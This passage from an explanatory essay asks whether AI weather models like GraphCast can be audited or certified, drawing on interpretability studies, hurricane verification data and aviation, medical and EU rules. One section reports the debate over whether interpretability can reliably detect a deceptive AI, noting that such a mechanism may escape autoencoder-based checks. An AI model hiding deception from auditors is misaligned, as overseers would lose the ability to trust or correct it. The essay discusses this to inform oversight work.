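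In all five autoencoders, though, several features carried information about a cyclone's position, and some of these also followed its pressure pattern. From the eighth layer onwards, the leading feature matched the storm's position six hours ahead better than its present position. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead, so we would expect this if those layers are computing the forecast. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mathai and colleagues, in which GraphCast features followed the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persisted from layer to layer. The general organization of the features may therefore be a better basis for an audit than any single feature. But Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the features, so they show only that the features correspond to cyclones, not that GraphCast uses them.

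### Features that matter but have no physical meaning

GraphCast would fail an audit that required all of a model's important features to correspond to known physics. When researchers rotate the weather around the globe, some of its features stay at the same points of the internal mesh instead of moving with the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call such features spurious and potentially undesirable. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) reports that removing one of them raised the error in 48-hour forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern by 19%, while removing a feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. The first feature is therefore important to the forecast, yet it corresponds to no recognizable atmospheric quantity. Many of the other mesh-fixed features mattered less.

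Gu and Last also studied two features with physical associations, one with rising air and the other with rotation near the surface. They tested them on seven cyclones that strengthened rapidly, using the rule

new activity = old activity + (s − 1) × max(old activity − normal activity, 0).

Normal activity is the feature's typical level at the same place and time of year without a storm. If the old activity is 10 and the normal activity is 4, then s = 0 lowers the feature's activity to 4 and s = 2 raises it to 16.

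Setting s to 0 for the rising-air feature reduced the predicted fall in the storms' central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, and doing so for the rotation feature reduced it by 3.0. Doing the same to unrelated features changed it by less than 0.1. However, the unrelated features were only about 2% as active inside the storms as the rising-air features, so this removed very little. A better control would use features that are just as active in the storms but unrelated to their strength.

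GraphCast tends to predict such storms too weak, and increasing the activity seemed to correct this. With the best value of s for each storm, the rising-air feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but a forecaster can't know that value until the storm is over. When Gu and Last chose s for each storm using only the other six, the rising-air feature increased the median error from 6.4 to 7.4 hectopascals, while the rotation feature reduced it to 2.5. Adding the average error from the other storms did slightly better, at 2.3.

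Gu and Last's experiments show that intervening on specific features can change the intensity GraphCast predicts. Gu and Last suggest that this locates the intensity error in those features, but the evidence doesn't establish whether the error originates there. A driver can counter a car's pull to the left by turning the steering wheel to the right, even if the steering wheel isn't faulty.

### How far is this from explaining a forecast?

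For each six-hour step, GraphCast computes about 336 million numbers at its mesh points (40,962 points × 512 numbers × 16 layers) and about eight times as many on the links between them. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps. The autoencoder studies leave out the links, which also carry information from layer to layer, and assign a physical meaning to only a few features.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) looked for broader patterns in GraphCast's activity. They built software to explore it and found a combination of neurons that followed waves in the middle latitudes. Its value was negative on the west side of each trough of low pressure and positive on the east. This pattern was clear in March 2016 but less pronounced on a day in June 2017, when the waves were less distinct. The researchers present such results as hypotheses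 for further research.

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) converted the activity after each layer of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather back into a weather map. All three models settled the large-scale pattern first and then added finer detail. Much of the forecast was present before the first layer. When they skipped all 16 of GraphCast's layers and used only the stages that convert weather maps into internal activity and back, the squared error for most variables was 30–70% of that of a forecast that assumes the weather won't change.

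To make these maps, Beylich and colleagues had to train a formula that translates each layer's activity into the form that the final stage expects. Since they trained it to match the network's final activity, the formula may do some of the forecasting itself. The similarity of the three models is still interesting because their designs differ considerably. The maps show the order in which a forecast takes shape, but not the calculation that produces it. The researchers call the work an early step and note that it does not directly relate the developing forecast to the model's weights.

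The activity that an autoencoder fails to rebuild may also be important. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. MacMillan and Ouellette avoided this loss by adding the missing activity back. This made their experiment cleaner but left that activity unexplained.

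Nobody can yet start from a GraphCast forecast of a hurricane's landfall and trace the calculation that put it there.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

For very small networks, an explanation of how the network works can support a mathematical guarantee about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different lists. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works.

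Gross and colleagues worked out that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. They used this to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy without trying every input. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

Gross and colleagues identified a key obstacle, which is that errors accumulate from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and ten unexplained parts can each shift the result by 1 point either way. If the shifts are random, they typically add up to about 3 points, so the answer is usually right. But a proof has to allow for all ten going the wrong way, and a 10-point shift would change the answer. As with formal verification, the problem would be far worse in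 a large network that runs repeatedly, and GraphCast has far too many possible inputs to test them all instead.

### The debate over interpretability as assurance

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He expected such scans to become a key part of how developers test and release their most capable models.

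In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued instead in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to provide highly reliable evidence that an advanced model is safe. He concluded that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. That month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that complex systems may have no explanation simple enough for people to understand, and that years of effort had produced little of practical value.

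By December 2025 the dispute had affected what researchers worked on. Nanda's team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on practical problems where it could measure progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of complete reverse-engineering. He and his colleagues had been training networks that have very few connections and are easier to explain.

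Barez and colleagues side mostly with Nanda. They conclude that interpretability should be one of several safeguards, not a guarantee on its own, and that the belief that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. But they regard the present limitations as open problems, not permanent barriers. Gu and Last are more hopeful about weather models. They think features could help with audits where reliability is essential, provided the same features appear in other models.

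Much of this disagreement depends on whether the goal is to find faults or to rule them out. Researchers can find a fault by identifying one mechanism that causes it, but to certify that the fault is absent, they have to account for everything in the network that could cause it. Meeting Amodei's target of detecting most problems would be very useful, but a model that passed could still have a problem the method misses.

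Autoencoders make it even harder to rule faults out, because researchers examine a simplified copy of the network's activity. Barez and colleagues point out that the original may still contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the copy. On present evidence, Nanda's position is more convincing for certification, though Amodei's is a reasonable aim for finding faults.

### What a certificate would need

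Suppose a regulator wants a certificate that a weather model will not underestimate a hurricane's strength merely because the storm is stronger than any in its training data. FourCastNet made this error after Sun and colleagues removed the strong cyclones from its training data.

The certificate would need a faithful account of how the model predicts a storm's strength. The best way to test the account is to use it to predict the effects of new interventions on storms that weren't used to develop it. Gu and Last ran a test of this kind when they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, and the rising-air feature failed.

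The account would also have to be complete for the property in question. It could ignore how the model forecasts temperatures in Siberia, but it would have to cover every way the model could underestimate a strong storm's intensity. A cyclone feature that explains the model's behaviour in 19 of 20 storms is not enough, because the twentieth may be the record-breaking one. For GraphCast, researchers would at least have to examine the links between mesh points as well as the points themselves.

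Finally, someone would have to show that the mechanism leads to safe behaviour. Even a perfect account of the network would only establish what it will predict, not what the hurricane will do. Knowledge of the atmosphere could help to show whether those predictions are sound. If researchers showed that the model predicts strengthening from the available heat and moisture, and that it applies the same rule to storms of every strength, they would have a reason to trust it beyond the record. They would still need observations to check that the rule gives the right amount of strengthening. A county deciding whether to evacuate also needs reliable small probabilities, and a model that gives only one forecast has none to certify.

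### Does chaos block the last step?

We can prove some things about a system's long-run behaviour even if the system is chaotic. In the fish pond, if this week's population is x, next week's is 4x(1 − x), where 1 is the most the pond can hold. If x is between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) is between 0 and ¼, so next week's population is also between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to every later week, so the population will never exceed what the pond can hold, even though we can't predict it a year ahead. A proof that a weather model never produces impossible winds could work in the same way. It would need to cover only one step, provided that each step ends in a state where the proof still applies.

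It is much harder to explain a particular long forecast. Suppose a simplified account of a model matches each six-hour step to within 1% of the error that a user can tolerate, and that discrepancies double every two days. Each step then adds a new discrepancy, while the earlier ones grow by a factor of about 1.09. In the worst case, the total after n steps is

1% × (1.09ⁿ − 1) / 0.09.

This reaches 100% after about 27 steps, or just under seven days. An account that is nearly perfect at every step may therefore fail to explain why the model put a storm where it did on day ten.

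Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, so very small gaps in an account of how such a model works may do less harm than similar gaps in an account of the atmosphere. But for the same reason, a proof that small changes in the inputs hardly affect the model's forecasts would not show that the weather is equally predictable.

Chaos is a smaller obstacle for an evacuation two days before landfall, because discrepancies growing at the same rate double only once in that time. The greater problem is that nobody has a faithful and complete account of how any AI weather model predicts a hurricane's track or strength, and there have been few extreme hurricanes to check such an account against.

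## What do forecasters and regulators require before relying on such systems?

Weather services already rely on AI models without fully understanding how the models work. ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally on February 25, 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts in July.

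ECMWF kept its physics-based model running alongside AIFS. Both models forecast the same weather every day, so a week that is hard to forecast lowers both models' scores. ECMWF also runs GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet daily for comparison. Its newsletter describes using forecasters' feedback to study how AIFS handles individual events, which may not show up in average scores.

*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that physical constraints, which rule out impossible outputs such as negative rainfall, substantially improved the model's rain forecasts. These constraints build some physical knowledge into the model, and engineers can impose them without knowing what the network's weights do.

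### What the AI model still needs from physics

ECMWF can't simply switch off its physics-based model, because AIFS starts each forecast from a weather map that the physics-based system helps to produce. ECMWF makes this map, called the analysis, much as it makes reanalysis data, by correcting a short physics-based forecast with observations. For a single temperature, the correction is

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast),
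K = forecast error variance / (forecast error variance + observation error variance).

If the short forecast is 20°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 0.5°C reads 22°C, then K is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the analysis is 21.6°C. Over an ocean with few instruments, the analysis depends much more on the physics-based forecast.

ECMWF notes that the vast majority of AI weather models depend on its physics-based system for their training data and starting maps. When ECMWF introduced the second version of its AI model, AIFS, it also upgraded the physics-based system to give AIFS a better analysis.

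A physics-based model is less useful as a fallback when it starts from the same analysis as the network. If the network has learned a bad rule for strong storms, the physics-based forecast may still be sound. But if faulty satellite data put a trough 200 km too far west in the analysis, both models will start with that error.

### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time forecasts in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the center and its partners tested the tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. The center also worked directly with Google DeepMind on a cyclone model.

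After the season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compared the forecasts with the center's final record of where each storm went. These were the average track errors in the Atlantic, in kilometres:

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 |
| DeepMind ensemble average | 49 | 123 | 321 |
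| Corrected consensus of several models | 58 | 162 | 301 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 70 | 190 | 323 |
| Main American physics-based model | 85 | 238 | 671 |
| Number of forecasts compared | 170 | 103 | 59 |

The DeepMind model's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days but 3% larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, it was 22% smaller at five days.

A low average error may just mean that the storms were easy to predict. The center therefore also calculates skill, which compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms:

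skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

Three days ahead, the baseline missed by 544 km on average. Measured against that error, the DeepMind model had a skill of 77% and the official forecast 72%.

The comparison left out the season's first two storms because the DeepMind model wasn't yet available. The 59 five-day forecasts therefore came from at most 11 named storms. Successive forecasts of the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so a 3% difference at five days means very little.

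The AI model did less well at forecasting storm strength. In the Atlantic, its average wind error three days ahead was 27 km/h, the same as the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, it was 24 km/h, against 19 km/h for the official forecast, and a physics-based hurricane model did best at four and five days. Cangialosi and colleagues also found that, between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts predicted more of the episodes of rapid strengthening than the models did.

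In the interview, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The center's own figures for Atlantic tracks in 2025 contradict this at every lead time up to four days. His claim is easier to defend for consistency and for eastern Pacific storm strength.

The official verification for 2026 has not yet appeared. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary figures up to September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. The DeepMind model's track error was up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, and the two were about equally accurate on storm strength. But the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, Isaias (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so the season is much better evidence about Pacific storms than about Atlantic hurricanes.

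Lowry also reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but predicted storm strength worse than a simple climatological estimate. In August 2026 ECMWF began correcting the model's output after each run, which cut the strength error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction covers only the single forecast, so Lowry advises continued caution about the ensemble's strength forecasts.

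### What human forecasters add

Forecasters at the hurricane center don't simply copy the best model. In 2026 they placed one official track for the Pacific storm Iselle between the corrected consensus and the DeepMind average. Hogsett gives a good reason for combining AI and physics-based models, which is that they make different types of errors. If two unbiased forecasts have the same typical error σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

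σ × √((1 + ρ)/2).

When two forecasts each have a typical error of 100 km, averaging them reduces the error to 71 km if their errors are unrelated, but only to 95 km if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging can help even when one model is worse. For example, combining forecasts with unrelated typical errors of 100 km and 150 km gives an error of about 90 km. A physics-based model may therefore be worth keeping after an AI model has become more accurate. This benefit holds only on average, though, and for Isaias the physics-based models would have shifted the predicted track in the wrong direction.

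Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes, and the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had much lower track errors than its competitors, but Lowry reports that its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. If a predicted landfall moves 150 km east in the morning and back in the evening, a county that follows it might order an evacuation and then cancel it.

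The center shows the uncertainty in a forecast track by drawing a cone around it. The cone is made of circles sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast's errors over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the three-day circle had a radius of 176 km. Like conformal prediction, this method uses past errors and requires no knowledge of how the forecasts were made. It also has the same weakness, since the circles are the same size whether a storm is easy or difficult to forecast.

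Forecasters would still like to understand the models. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why a model is right makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". Hogsett says researchers are studying why the models give the answers they do, and that this may take a few years. The center began using the models anyway, so it evidently considers that understanding desirable but not required.

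### Public confidence

The public is more cautious. In August 2026 the Met Office, the UK's weather service, published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 11% were very confident in machine-learning forecasts, compared with 30% for traditional ones. The shares with at least some confidence were 49.4% and 87.7%. Meteorological Technology International reports that about 45% thought AI forecasts would be accurate, against about 78% for physics-based ones.

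These answers are weak evidence of whether the models deserve trust. In the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, Edward Pope, who led the study, attributes the result to "rational scepticism", because AI forecasts aren't routinely available to the public. Respondents were judging a possible technology without having seen a model's record. Their lack of confidence is reasonable, but it doesn't count against the hurricane center's verification.

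A warning saves lives only if people act on it, so a weather service could improve its forecasts and still protect fewer people if it lost their trust. Publishing the AI model's errors beside those of the older model would help people decide whether to trust it based on its performance.

### Aviation: test the system and limit the damage

Aviation regulators have to decide whether a system is safe before it carries passengers, whereas a weather service can learn from a bad forecast and issue another one six hours later. For conventional flight software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test that the code meets it. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no particular line of code makes it recognize a runway.

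The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an alternative in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). A developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera that helps a pilot land, these might include daylight, a minimum visibility and certain types of runway. The developer then shows that the data represent those conditions, measures performance on separate data, and provides evidence that the network will cope with new cases and small disturbances. Once the system is in use, a monitor checks that conditions stay within the domain. The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval.

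The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a model performs well and some understanding of how it works. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to trace faults, while pilots need explanations they can use during the flight. But EASA accepts that people may not be able to understand the model well enough. Where doubt remains, designers can add safeguards such as a monitor or a conventional backup system.

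Such safeguards can make the testing manageable. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output on 1 landing in 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these and hands over to a working backup. A dangerous output then gets through on

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 landing in a million.

By the 3/n rule, supporting the first figure takes about 30,000 landings without a failure, and supporting the second takes about 300 dangerous outputs, all caught by the monitor. Testing the complete system directly would take 3 million landings. Testing the parts separately works only if the monitor catches real failures as reliably as it caught those in the test.

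A pilot can also stay within an approved domain more easily than a hurricane forecaster can. In fog, the pilot can switch off the camera system and land by other means. A forecaster must still forecast a storm stronger than any on record, and the physics-based fallback may be less accurate.

### Medical devices: performance, or a doctor who can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on performance evidence. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the system correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage, missing about one in eight, and 89.5% of those without it. But the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so many patients would otherwise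 have had no examination.

The study measured whether the system detected the damage, not whether fewer patients went blind, but doctors already had good reason to think that early treatment protects sight.

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA recommends that developers describe the model and its data and report performance for relevant groups of patients. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan that states what they may change later, how they will test the changes and what the risks are. This partly solves the problem of updates, because developers can make the planned changes without a new application each time.

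Understanding more directly affects which software the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A program that recommends a drug by applying a published guideline to a patient's test results might qualify. An opaque network that gives only a risk score would have difficulty qualifying. The law lets a doctor's ability to check the reasoning replace the FDA's review of the software. That is sensible if doctors do check, but a busy doctor may accept a recommendation without reading the reasons.

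### The EU AI Act: declared accuracy and usable information

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems classed as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and developers must state that level and how they measured it. The Act sets no general minimum, since an error rate that is acceptable for sorting job applications may be far too high for controlling a power grid. Under the same article, developers can use backup systems to make a system more robust.

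Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must describe the system's purpose, its limitations and the foreseeable conditions that could make it dangerous or less accurate. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

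How much understanding of the model Article 13 requires is debatable. "Interpreting" an output could mean knowing how the network computed it, but the information the article lists is mostly about what the output means and when it may be wrong. A hospital could know that a model's 20% risk score is well calibrated for adults and untested on children without knowing what the model's weights do. On this reading, the Act requires performance evidence and practical knowledge of a system's limits, but not a mechanistic account of its computation. EASA and the FDA don't require a complete mechanistic account either.

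Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply these duties. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list includes systems that set priorities for dispatching ambulances and fire engines, but not weather forecasting as such. An AI weather model could therefore influence an evacuation without being subject to these duties.

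### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators can also allow a system into use before they have much evidence about it, then reduce supervision as the evidence grows. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

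The first stage should reveal common errors before they reach patients. If 3% of prescriptions are unsuitable and the physician recognizes all of them, the physician has a 95% chance of finding at least one among 100 patients. An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 patients and a 39% chance in the first 500. If the physician recognizes only half of these rarer errors, the chance of finding one by the 500th patient falls to 22%.

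Weekly samples reveal errors even more slowly. Suppose the system later treats 200 patients a week and makes an error in 1% of cases, and a physician checks 20 of the prescriptions each week. Only 18% of the weekly samples would contain an error, so the first would appear after five to six weeks on average. By then the system would have made about 11 errors. Sampling could reveal a sudden, large deterioration sooner. For example, if an update raised the error rate to 20%, the next sample would almost certainly include an error.

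More reviews would not solve every problem. If a patient fails to mention a pregnancy or sends a misleading photograph, a physician who sees only the same information may make the same mistake as the system. Physicians may also approve a doubtful choice because the system suggested it. Without a comparison group, the reviews can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would have after an ordinary visit.

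The schedule is also based on the number of patients treated rather than the number of treatments completed. Acne creams often take two or three months to work. If the pilot treated 50 patients a week, it would reach the 500th after 10 weeks, when many of the earliest patients would not yet know whether their treatment had worked. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, soon know the results of nearly all their forecasts. Utah could wait for follow-up reports from the first 100 patients before relaxing supervision.

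For a mild skin treatment, relaxing oversight gradually is still reasonable, because a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream before it does lasting harm. If the system could prescribe drugs that cause permanent injury, reviewing its decisions afterwards would be too late for some patients. The short list of permitted treatments probably prevents more serious harm than the weekly sample does.
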